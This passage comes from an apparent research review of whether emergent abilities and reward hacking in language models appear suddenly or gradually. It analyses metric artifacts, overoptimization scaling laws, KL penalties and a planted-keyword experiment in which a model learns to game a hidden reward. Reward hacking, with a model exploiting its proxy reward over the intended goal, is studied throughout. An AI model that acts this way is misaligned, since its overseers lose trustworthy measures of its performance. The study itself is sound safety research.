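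Later work on forecasting supports the practical side of their argument. *DataDecide*, a 2025 project, trained models on 25 text collections and tested how well small models predict the results of larger ones. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), scores based on the probability of the correct answer made results on MMLU and four other benchmarks more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target computing power.

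### Did the jumps really disappear?

Berti and colleagues are not convinced by the reply. One of their objections is that token edit distance can treat a large numerical error as a small one. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 is only one token away from the right answer but off by 7,000. This is a good reason not to use edit distance to judge how useful a model's arithmetic is, but a weaker reason to reject it as evidence of gradual change, since the model produces its answer token by token and a score can track its progress without measuring usefulness.

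Their point about axes is stronger. When Schaeffer and colleagues added test data, they also plotted accuracy on a logarithmic scale. Between roughly 10 billion and 100 billion parameters, accuracy on some of the arithmetic tasks still went from under 10% to almost 100%. The logarithmic plot shows that the small models were improving, so someone could have anticipated the rise, but the rise is just as steep.

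In their survey, Berti and colleagues also criticize the emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen BIG-Bench. The score is the gap between the best and worst results divided by the typical gap between neighboring model sizes. Berti and colleagues say that Schaeffer and colleagues required a score above 100, and suggest that 20 to 100 might also indicate emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues' definition of the score includes no cutoff. Berti and colleagues' example of a jump, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, gets only 8.5. With so few model sizes, the score is a poor guide to emergence at either cutoff.

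Berti and colleagues also point to tasks where Wei and colleagues found jumps even with partial credit, including French-to-English translation, where the survey cites a jump in BLEU, a standard translation score. But BLEU is not a smooth measure. It counts the one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match a reference translation, multiplies the four counts, and takes the fourth root. If no four-word sequence matches, the score is zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that even a perfect three-word translation scores zero, so their account would predict a jump in BLEU.

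### A bend that survives continuous metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, answered the reply with new training runs. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, testing a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. They plotted performance against pretraining loss, the model's average loss on the general text it learns from, rather than against model size. On 12 sets of test questions, models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well.

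On eight of the tests, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The four tests were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. On MMLU, for example, accuracy stayed at about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

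Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option showed the same flat stretch and the same turning point. The Brier score, where lower is better, was already falling before the turning point, which would support the artifact account if the fall reflected growing knowledge. They explain the early fall by showing that a model that knows nothing about the questions can halve its score by becoming less confident. If it always gives option A a probability of 1, the squared errors add up to 0 when A is correct and 2 when it isn't, an average of 1.5. If it gives every option 0.25, the errors always add up to 0.75. Only scores below 0.75 show knowledge, and the models went below it only after the turning point.

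They suggest the same problem affects the LaMDA result. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, random guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks they plotted, and only the largest LaMDA model beat it. In that case, the smooth curves mostly show models improving from worse than chance toward chance. The division is an assumption, but it fits the reply's formula for two-option questions, where random guessing scores (1 − 0.5)², or 0.25.

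Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, though, not a jump. They describe performance as climbing gradually once the loss falls below 2.2. A researcher who saw only the flat part would have had no warning of the climb, so the result supports the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable, but it gives little support to the claim that they rise steeply. Du and colleagues also didn't rescore the math problems with a continuous metric. The link between loss and ability depends on the training text, and Berti and colleagues cite work in which two models had equal loss on text but very different abilities.

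### Two clusters of training runs

Most of these curves have only one training run at each size. For the main experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 copies of a small network at each size, differing only in their random seed. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards with hints marking each position, and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

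At many sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that could not. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually, except for one sharp rise between two and three layers. The average score of those runs also rose gradually. A second task, counting, had 250 runs per size. With the same data and training settings, scores jumped suddenly as size increased for one seed and followed an almost straight line for another.

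The groups could still have come from the scoring, which counted an addition as correct only if every digit was right. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a continuous error score. For each test problem, they measured the network's loss on every token of the correct answer, given the correct tokens before it. They then took the largest loss from each problem and averaged these over all the problems. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.99 to 39 tokens of a 40-token answer and 0.05 to the other one. The average loss is only 0.08, which hides the one token likely to make the answer wrong, while the largest loss is 3.0. If that token's probability rises to 0.5, the largest loss falls to 0.69, and at 0.95 it falls to 0.05. The two groups were still visible with this score, even though it has no cutoff.

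Using loss also rules out a less obvious artifact. Percentages are bounded at 0 and 100, so they can make one broad group of runs look like two. If the runs' log-odds formed a single wide hump around zero, most of the percentages would fall near 0 or 100. Loss has no upper limit, so it can't squeeze failed runs together in this way.

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would be too expensive, so the researchers modified existing ones. They took Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, 80 runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group near 0% accuracy and a group at 25% or more. A statistical test on the loss rejected the hypothesis that the runs formed a single group (p < 0.001). With more than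 20% MMLU questions, all 80 runs scored around chance or better, as did the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 10%. Since guessing scores 25%, the runs near zero were failing to give a valid option, so the split mostly reflects whether a model had relearned the exam's format.

The third experiment is the closest to reward hacking. Small language models learned to turn statements into questions. Two rules fit every question in the training data, but only one works on the test. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the first auxiliary verb. The incorrect rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" With six layers and a training mix that favored the correct rule, most of the 80 runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. With three layers, the scores formed a single group around 70%.

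In these results, each run either learns the skill or fails to, so the difference between a failed model and a successful one is real, but the size at which a single curve jumps is partly luck. The minimum size needed for any run to succeed can be much smaller, and Zhao and colleagues found that the group of successful runs appears abruptly once networks reach that minimum. They overstate the 2023 reply when they cite it as showing that 8% of BIG-Bench's apparent breakthroughs remain emergent. The reply's 92% is the share of claimed abilities that appeared under certain metrics, and it does not show that the rest survived a continuous metric.

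Averages over many models look smooth, as this account would predict. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks in two sets of public models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569. This result is compatible with sudden changes in individual runs. Berti and colleagues also describe experiments in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text. Below a critical share of biographies, models memorized almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. This transition also appears in the loss on held-out text.

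### Sudden learning within one run

Reward hacking usually develops during training, so evidence from single runs may be more relevant than scaling curves. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. It used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The jump came at different times for different seeds, and earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten seeds did at each of the two largest sizes.

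The researchers also looked for the cause of the jump. Attention heads are the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it uses. At the jump, several heads went from spreading their attention evenly to focusing on the tokens that mattered. When the researchers took the checkpoint just before the jump and imposed the later attention patterns on up to 16 heads, they recovered most of the improvement, so the change in attention was a cause of the new ability and not just a side effect. This result partly meets Zhao's test for a new mechanism.

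The timing is less certain because, after the first few hundred steps, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Each jump therefore took at most 0.7% of training, but it could have been gradual within that interval. Plotting probability instead of log-odds may also hide growth while the probability is low. The main analysis uses one test question per task because the jump comes at slightly different times for different questions, and averaging them would make it look more gradual.

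That blurring can also create an artifact by making sudden changes look gradual. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) divides the loss curve into parts for different examples and different directions of change in the network, and finds many sudden improvements that the average hides. A smooth average loss, which the 2023 reply starts from, is therefore weak evidence that each skill develops smoothly.

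Sudden changes can still be predictable. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), a formula based on batch size and context length gave good predictions of when they would form, and the timing varied little across three seeds. Baherwani and colleagues found much more variation between seeds on their tasks, so predictability probably depends on the skill. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that which jumps reflect real internal changes is still an open question.

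### What carries over to reward hacking

The p^L argument applies to hack rates when an exploit works only if every step succeeds, as in the earlier coding agent example. Many exploits can be written in more than one way, so the overall rate is higher than the formula gives for any single version. The rate can still rise steeply while each token's probability changes only slightly.

Pass/fail graders raise a similar concern. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which examines sudden misalignment in language models, argues that alignment has no smooth metric because the models used as judges give yes-or-no verdicts. However, the average of many such verdicts on one checkpoint estimates a probability, which can change gradually. A larger problem arises when researchers apply a cutoff to that average, as they do when they date the onset of hacking.

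Wide gaps between model sizes are less of a problem in research on reward hacking than in the dispute over emergent abilities. The two largest GPT-3 models in the 2023 tests differ in size by a factor of 26, while neighboring networks in Pan and colleagues' experiments seem to be much closer in size. Studies that follow a single training run don't have this problem.

Du and colleagues object to measuring progress by the probability of the correct option alone, because the wrong options can become more probable at the same time. Similarly, a coding model may assign a rising probability to an exploit's text simply because it is getting better at writing code. To detect a growing preference for hacking, researchers should compare the exploit's probability with that of an honest solution.

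The finding that runs form two groups probably carries over to reward hacking, since it also appears in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), six of eight runs with one training method learned to solve several types of equation, while the other two stalled. Across the experiments, stalled runs solved mostly the easiest type. The models that learned the wrong grammar rule are an even closer parallel, because they did well on the training questions by following a different rule from the one the test measured. In that experiment, though, both rules fit the training questions equally well. In reward hacking, the proxy favors the exploit, so more runs should adopt it as training continues.

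Other parts of the argument do not apply to reward hacking. Mean true reward is often already continuous, as in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, so changing the metric can't make a drop in it disappear. A new metric can only show whether the policy changed as abruptly as its consequences did.

Reward hacking differs from emergent abilities mainly because training selects for it. In a scaling curve, each point is a separately trained model, and its score on the arithmetic test plays no part in its training. In reinforcement learning, each successful exploit makes further ones more likely. Suppose an exploit takes 50 particular tokens and the agent makes 64 attempts per training step. When each token has a probability of 0.90, the exploit succeeds in about 28% of steps, usually just once. At 0.95 it succeeds about five times per step, and at 0.99 about 39 times. If the proxy rewards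 only complete exploits, the all-or-nothing score determines how often the agent is rewarded for hacking, and therefore how fast hacking grows. Replotting the run with a smoother metric might reveal earlier signs of the exploit, but it wouldn't change the rewards the agent received.

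## True reward against optimization pressure: an abrupt model and smooth measurements

Training pushes a policy toward whatever earns proxy reward, but true reward could fall gradually or all at once. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe a geometric model in which the best policy can switch abruptly to a very different one. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Measurements on language models look much smoother. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that true reward rises and then declines along a simple curve.

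### A polytope of visits

Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state (a situation the agent can be in), with later steps counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a visit after t steps has a weight of 0.9^t, so the weights of all visits add up to 10. Expected reward is the sum of these weighted frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. For a given policy, the expected proxy reward and expected true reward use the same frequencies and differ only in the reward assigned to each state and action.

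The possible sets of frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, like a polygon but often with more dimensions. Its corners are policies that always take the same action in a given state, and every other policy lies between them. Since expected proxy reward is a linear function on this shape, at least one corner maximizes it.

The researchers' simplest example has two states and two actions. Each policy visits the four state-action pairs with certain frequencies, and the possible combinations of frequencies form a polygon in a plane. The researchers optimized different proxies at 30 levels of pressure, from almost random behavior to almost the best policy for the proxy. With one proxy, true reward rose until the path of policies hit the edge of the polygon, then fell as the path turned toward the upper-left corner. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward had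 been on the other side of a critical value, the best policy for the proxy would have been at the lower-left corner.

To illustrate the turn with invented numbers, suppose the phone company's chatbot gets equal numbers of billing questions and fault reports, and can answer each one briefly or at length. Let x be the share of billing questions it answers briefly, and y the share of fault reports it answers briefly. Brief answers end chats sooner, so they raise the proxy, which is 2x + y. Customers like brief answers about bills but not about faults, so the true reward is 3x − y. Both x and y start at 0.5.

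The fastest way to raise the proxy is to increase x twice as fast as y. When x reaches 1, y is 0.75, and true reward has risen from 1 to 2.25. The chatbot now answers every billing question briefly, so it can raise the proxy further only by raising y. That lifts the proxy from 2.75 to 3 but lowers true reward from 2.25 to 2. The true reward curve bends sharply where x reaches 1, but it doesn't jump.

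The jump comes from changing the proxy. If a brief answer to a fault report earns 0.01 points instead of 1, the best policy still answers every fault report briefly, for a true reward of 2. If a brief answer loses 0.01 points, the best policy answers none briefly, and the true reward is 3. When Karwowski and colleagues write that the policy "snaps to a different endpoint", they mean this kind of switch, which happens when the angle between the proxy and the true reward passes a critical value, not when pressure on a single proxy increases.

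To find out how often true reward falls, they tested four types of small environment, including grid mazes and randomly generated ones, with ten proxies per run at different distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, true reward fell after a peak. Any fall counted, however small or gradual, so the figure doesn't measure how sharp the falls were. Most falls were probably small, since the fitted average fall in follow-up experiments was about 3% or less of the range between the worst and best possible true reward.

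The horizontal axis can make these falls look more sudden than they are. The researchers reward the agent for acting randomly, with a bonus of strength α, and define optimization pressure as e^(−α), which lies between 0 and 1. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 takes up 9% of the axis but cuts the bonus to about a tenth, making the proxy ten times as strong relative to it. On their fitted line, true reward peaks between about 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the proxy, so most of the decline happens at the far right of the plot.

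### What a fall in mean true reward implies

A jump in mean true reward requires a jump in how often the agent visits different states or actions. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the agent has 10 discounted visits to distribute. If its expected true reward falls from 8 to 6, it must have moved at least 2 of those visits, or 20%, to other states or actions. A sudden fall in mean true reward therefore can't come from scoring alone, as a sudden fall in exam accuracy can.

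This applies to the exact average, not to an estimate from a few rollouts or a single seed, or to a score that applies a cutoff to the average. If the drops that Pan and colleagues marked as transitions persist across repeated runs, the agents really did start spending their time differently. Each decision may still have changed only a little, as with the car's wait on the ramp.

### How a penalty smooths the switch

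Developers of language models often try to keep a policy close to its starting point, and they usually measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. KL is the sum of p(x) ln(p(x)/p₀(x)) over all possible outputs x, where p(x) and p₀(x) are the probabilities of x under the new and starting policies. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy gives more probability to outputs that the starting policy rarely produced.

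Suppose training maximizes the expected proxy reward minus β times KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Under the best policy, each output's probability is its starting probability times e^(proxy reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *GARDO* (2025), a study of reward hacking in image generators, uses this to compare two outputs. Their probability ratio is the starting ratio times e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference between their proxy rewards.

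Now suppose there are just two behaviors, an honest one and a hack that earns Δ more proxy reward. Taking logarithms gives

log-odds of hacking = starting log-odds + Δ/β.

The log-odds therefore rise linearly with 1/β, which grows as the penalty weakens. Raising the hack rate from 10% to 90% moves the log-odds from −2.2 to 2.2, which requires 1/β to increase by about 4.4/Δ. The table assumes that the starting policy hacks once in 10,000 attempts.

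| Proxy advantage of the hack (Δ) | 1/β at a 10% hack rate | 1/β at 50% | 1/β at 90% | Increase from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70 | 92 | 114 | 44 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.14 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.070 | 0.092 | 0.114 | 0.044 |

A researcher who tried whole-number values of 1/β would see a gradual rise when Δ is 1, with hack rates of 10%, 23%, 45%, 69% and 86% at values from 7 to 11. When Δ is 10, the hack rates at values of 0, 1 and 2 would be 0.01%, 69% and 99.998%. The second result looks like a phase transition, although the same formula produced both.

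In every row, however, 1/β grows by the same factor of about 1.6 as the hacking rate rises from 10% to 90%. On a logarithmic axis, the four curves would have the same shape, and their steepness would depend only on how rare the hack was at first. The factor is 2.8 if the starting policy hacks in 1% of attempts and 1.4 if it hacks in one in a million.

Long tasks can make Δ large even if the hack gains little at each step. In the earlier invented traffic example, stopping the car raised average speed by 0.8 meters per second. If the agent collects that gain as reward at each of 270 steps, Δ is 216, and 1/β has to rise by only 0.02. As β approaches zero, the policy moves to the corner of the polytope with the highest proxy reward, even if that corner's advantage over the others is tiny.

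In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) study training with an unreliable checker and find a similar contrast between a sharp limit and a smooth approach to it. Let J be the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In their mathematical model, which has no KL penalty at this stage, wrong answers eventually disappear if J is positive and take over completely if J is negative. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code with artificially corrupted rewards. Its accuracy on new problems improved when J was above zero and got worse when J was below it.

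The jump at J = 0 is in the endpoint of unlimited training. When J is close to zero, the model predicts that accuracy changes very slowly during training, so accuracy after a fixed number of steps should vary smoothly with J. A KL penalty would smooth the endpoint as well. If training uses the checker's verdicts directly as reward, a wrong answer has a proxy advantage of −J. With half of the starting answers wrong and β at 0.1, the formula gives an endpoint with 27% wrong answers at J = 0.1, 50% at J = 0 and 73% at J = −0.1.

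The two-behavior formula describes the best policy for each penalty, but training may not reach that policy. Agents learn from the outputs they sample, so a run that never samples the hack can't learn it. The formula also doesn't describe how the hack rate changes from one training step to the next.

### When a new policy comes within reach

Karwowski and colleagues let the agent reach every policy in the polytope. A small network may be unable to represent some of these policies, or may never learn them in training. When a more capable agent can reach a new policy, its best available policy may be far from the less capable agent's best.

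Suppose an honest policy earns 10 in both proxy and true reward, while a hack earns a proxy reward of 10.1 and a true reward of 0. An agent that can't carry out the hack stays honest, but a slightly more capable one that can will switch if there is no penalty for changing. Its proxy reward rises by 1% and its true reward falls to zero. True reward can therefore drop suddenly without a jump in proxy reward, and someone who watched only the proxy would probably miss the drop. Pan and colleagues' description of a transition does, however, include a jump in the proxy.

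Gradual improvement at carrying out the hack can have the same effect. Suppose an attempt earns 10.1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and does nothing the designers want in either case. At a success rate of 98%, attempting the hack earns 9.9 on average, less than the 10 earned by behaving honestly. At 99.5% it earns 10.05, which is more. The best policy switches at about 99%, so a small improvement in skill can take the true reward from 10 to 0. The jump is real, but a researcher who measured how often the agent could complete the hack when told to try would be able to predict it.

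A KL penalty can prevent this kind of switch, because Δ is only 0.1. For example, an agent might always be able to complete the hack but initially use it only once in 10,000 attempts. A penalty with β = 0.1 would then hold the hack rate to about 0.03%, while with β = 0.01 the rate would be 69%.

### Smooth curves from learned reward models

Gao and colleagues studied training from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and a language model then learns to get high scores from it. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels.

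They then optimized against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The language model doesn't change, but the selected answers differ more from its typical ones as n increases. The other method was ordinary reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in most experiments.

The researchers plotted the true reward R against d, the square root of KL, with the starting score set to zero. Two formulas fitted the results:

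- Best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b are positive and differ between methods and proxies. They are α and β in the paper, but this β is unrelated to the penalty. True reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, this is at d = a/2b, where the true reward is a²/4b. A caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/2b, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the true reward there is b times that distance.

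| Distance d, relative to the peak | KL, relative to the peak | Best-of-n: share of peak reward | Reinforcement learning: share of peak reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |

These percentages are the same for all values of a and b, so neither formula can produce a sudden drop. With reinforcement learning, a policy has to go about 2.7 times as far as the distance at which the true reward peaks before it loses everything it gained. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, except that the reinforcement learning formula could use the same value of a for all sizes.

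Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data well, not because a theory predicted them, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. That increase in n raised d, the square root of KL, only from 2.4 to 3.2, because KL for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

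Both curves have a single peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theorem that true reward either keeps moving in one direction as optimization increases or reverses exactly once. The theorem's only condition on true reward is that it is bounded, which looks too weak. For example, a model could have four behaviors with increasing proxy rewards, where the first and third are bad and the second and fourth are good. If their starting probabilities fall quickly enough from the first to the fourth, each behavior dominates in turn as the KL penalty weakens, and true reward rises, falls and rises again. Even a curve with a single peak can drop abruptly after it.

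### What later work confirms and changes

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. They trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using seven penalty strengths, and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to a reference summary. With weak penalties, most models did best about a quarter of the way through the training data and then got worse.

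Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in the square root of KL, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact formula. Each run also had only five checkpoints, too few to show whether a fall between two of them was gradual or sudden.

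Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a theoretical reason for the square root in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy within a KL of K can then improve the average by at most σ√(2K), which is 2σ at K = 2 and 4σ at K = 8. The same argument, applied to the negative of the reward, limits how far the average can fall below its starting point.

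Their main addition is to account for the amount of preference data. With M comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence K or of ln M, whichever is smaller, so beyond a certain KL only more data can increase it. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true reward and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward and a linear fit in ln M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. These fits don't test how steeply true reward falls after the peak.

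### Does the axis hide a jump?

A plot against KL can hide a sudden change, because KL measures how much the policy has changed. In the example with two behaviors and a starting hack rate of 1 in 10,000, KL depends only on the current hack rate.

| Hack rate | KL | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 2.8 |

The proxy advantage Δ doesn't appear in this table. However abruptly the policy switches as the penalty weakens, the hack rate follows the same gradual curve when plotted against the square root of KL. If the hack rate jumped from 0.01% to 90% in a single training step, the plot would show two points far apart on that curve, and a fitted line would hide the gap between them.

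This probably isn't what happened in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs. They report that without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The square root of KL therefore grew roughly in proportion to the steps, so true reward would look smooth plotted against training time as well as against the square root of KL.

It isn't a problem for best-of-n either, because there the researchers calculated KL from n instead of measuring it. Suppose a hack that appears once in 10,000 answers always gets the highest proxy score. Best-of-n then selects it 10% of the time when n is about 1,050 and 90% of the time when n is about 23,000. On the researchers' axis, those points are at 2.4 and 3.0, so most of the switch would happen within a small part of the plot. A single hack of this kind, equally common for all prompts, would have produced a visible drop.

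KL is still a poor measure of how much optimization has occurred. Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare methods, since reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows a more extreme problem. If a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not very rare, a policy can gain a huge proxy reward with almost no KL.

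For example, suppose the proxy overrates an output by more than t points with probability 1/t². Errors above 1,000 points then occur once in a million outputs. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of proxy reward on average, at a KL of about 0.08. A policy that produces errors above 100,000 points once in 10,000 outputs gains just as much at a KL of about 0.001. Proxy reward would rise sharply near zero KL, while the true reward would hardly change, because almost every output would be the same as before. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly seemed to have light tails, so heavy tails are unlikely to explain the curves measured so far.

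### Averaging over many prompts

Averaging is a more likely source of smoothness. Each point on Gao and colleagues' curves combines many prompts, and a flaw in the proxy may be easier to exploit on some prompts than on others. Suppose the prompts fall into five equal groups, and the highest-scoring answer to each prompt is a hack. Depending on the group, hacks make up 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the model's answers. Within each group, best-of-n switches from mostly honest answers to mostly hacks over a limited range of n. But the average hack rate across the groups is 15% at n = 10, 35% at 100, 55% at 1,000 and 75% at 10,000. This steady rise of about 20 percentage points with each tenfold increase in n hides the individual switches.

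Gao and colleagues note that the trend is less clean for individual questions than for the average, and give the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as an example. At n = 10, the proxy selected the right answer, a sponge, which had a true reward of 0.48. At n = 100, it selected an answer about a tornado, with a true reward of −0.34, and at n = 30,000 one about a pothole, with a true reward of 0.55. Each score comes from a single selected answer, so these jumps don't show that the underlying curve is abrupt. Repeating the selection many times for the same question would give a smooth average.

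In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) looked for reward hacking that averages miss. The study followed 64 prompts through the training of small language models. It counted a change between two checkpoints as reward hacking if the proxy score for a prompt rose while an AI judge's score fell. In 3 of 12 settings, individual prompts met this definition even though the averages over all prompts never did. In the setting with the most hacking, 37 of 256 changes (14%) counted as reward hacking.

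That evidence is weak because noise alone could produce such counts. In the same setting, both scores rose 26 times, both fell 27 times, and the proxy fell while the judge's score rose 30 times. If the two scores moved independently, with rises and falls equally likely, each of the four combinations would occur about 30 times, and the difference between 30 and 37 is well within chance. A better test would sample many answers to each prompt at each checkpoint, to separate changes in the policy from random variation between answers.

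### Which hacks these experiments could find

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the original model. A hack that the model produces once in 10 million answers would make up at most 0.6% of the selected answers at n = 60,000. Aouad and colleagues also tested an approximation of the best KL-penalized policy, but it only reweighted 8,192 existing answers per prompt. A pool of that size has about an 8% chance of containing a hack that occurs once in 100,000 answers. Smooth curves from these methods therefore give little information about very rare exploits, which reinforcement learning can amplify much further once it finds them.

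Gao and colleagues also didn't vary capability much. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the true reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. This is some evidence against the idea that larger policies hack more suddenly, but two sizes are too few to rule out a jump at other sizes. They didn't think their models were capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they suggest that such manipulation might come with phase changes that break the trends they found.

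The kind of flaw probably also affects how abrupt the change looks. A learned reward model can have many small errors, such as overrating long answers, and a policy can exploit them to any degree, which can differ from prompt to prompt. In Pan and colleagues' highway simulation, the same large exploit, a car stopped on the ramp, was available in every rollout, so there was much less variation for averaging over rollouts to smooth out.

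## A planted keyword: how steady reinforcement produces a sudden rise

An exploit that works on every prompt is easier to track through a training run, because averaging over prompts hides little of its growth. Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted model training, planted such an exploit in experiments described in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The researchers gave a small language model extra reward for using a particular word, such as "silver", that had nothing to do with its task.

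The model was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which has about a billion parameters. In a typical task it had to write a short response about the benefits of exercise while following nine rules, such as writing exactly five sentences, using no commas and including the word "energy" at least twice. Automatic checks of these rules gave a visible reward between 0 and 1. The hidden reward was 1 if the response contained "silver" and 0 if it didn't. Training used a weighted average of the two:

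combined reward = (1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward

Here the combined reward is the proxy, and the visible reward stands in for the true reward. Suppose the hidden reward's weight w is 0.2. A response that passes eight of the nine checks without using "silver" scores 0.71. One that uses "silver" and passes only seven scores 0.82, so using the word raises the score even if the response fails one more check. The prompt contains no mention of the hidden reward, so the model can discover it only by happening to use the word. Each run lasted 100 training steps, with 128 responses per step.

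### From one story in 640 to half of them

To vary how rare the hack was at first, the researchers dropped the nine rules and asked for a story about an ancient forest. They rewarded a different word in each run and recorded how many steps passed before half of the stories contained it.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
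| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% at step 100 and was still climbing. The rarer words took longer here, but the coding runs in *SimHack* showed no such regular pattern.

The lowest baselines are very uncertain. Every percentage in the table matches a whole number of stories out of 640, which is five batches of 128. If that was the sample, "Tuesday" appeared in one story, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. One story in 640 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%, so we can't be sure that "Tuesday" was rarer than "ocean".

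Prime Intellect says that above a baseline rate of about 1%, each doubling of the rate saves three to five steps, and that the effect flattens below that. The first claim fits the table, but the second mostly doesn't. "Ocean" and "copper" do take almost the same time, but going from "ocean" to "midnight" saves about 15 steps per doubling, and going from "Tuesday" to "copper" saves more than 55. Overall, rarity therefore adds more time below 1% than above it.

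The researchers also conclude that no level of rarity is safe, because training amplifies any behavior with a nonzero probability. But a run has to sample a behavior before training can amplify it, and a hack that occurs once in a million responses has about a 1.3% chance of appearing in the 12,800 responses of a 100-step run.

### Three phases and a peak in variance

In another experiment, the researchers tracked "silver" step by step and described three phases. At first the word hardly ever appeared. Then its rate rose from near zero to about 50% over roughly 20 steps. In the last phase, which they call liftoff, the rate stayed above 50%.

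They also measured how much the hidden reward varied among responses to the same prompt. This variance was close to zero at first, climbed steeply during the rise, and fell once nearly every response contained the word. In every run where the model learned the hack, the variance peaked within two steps of liftoff, when 34% to 58% of responses contained the word. Prime Intellect describes this peak as the moment when training pushes hardest toward the hack.

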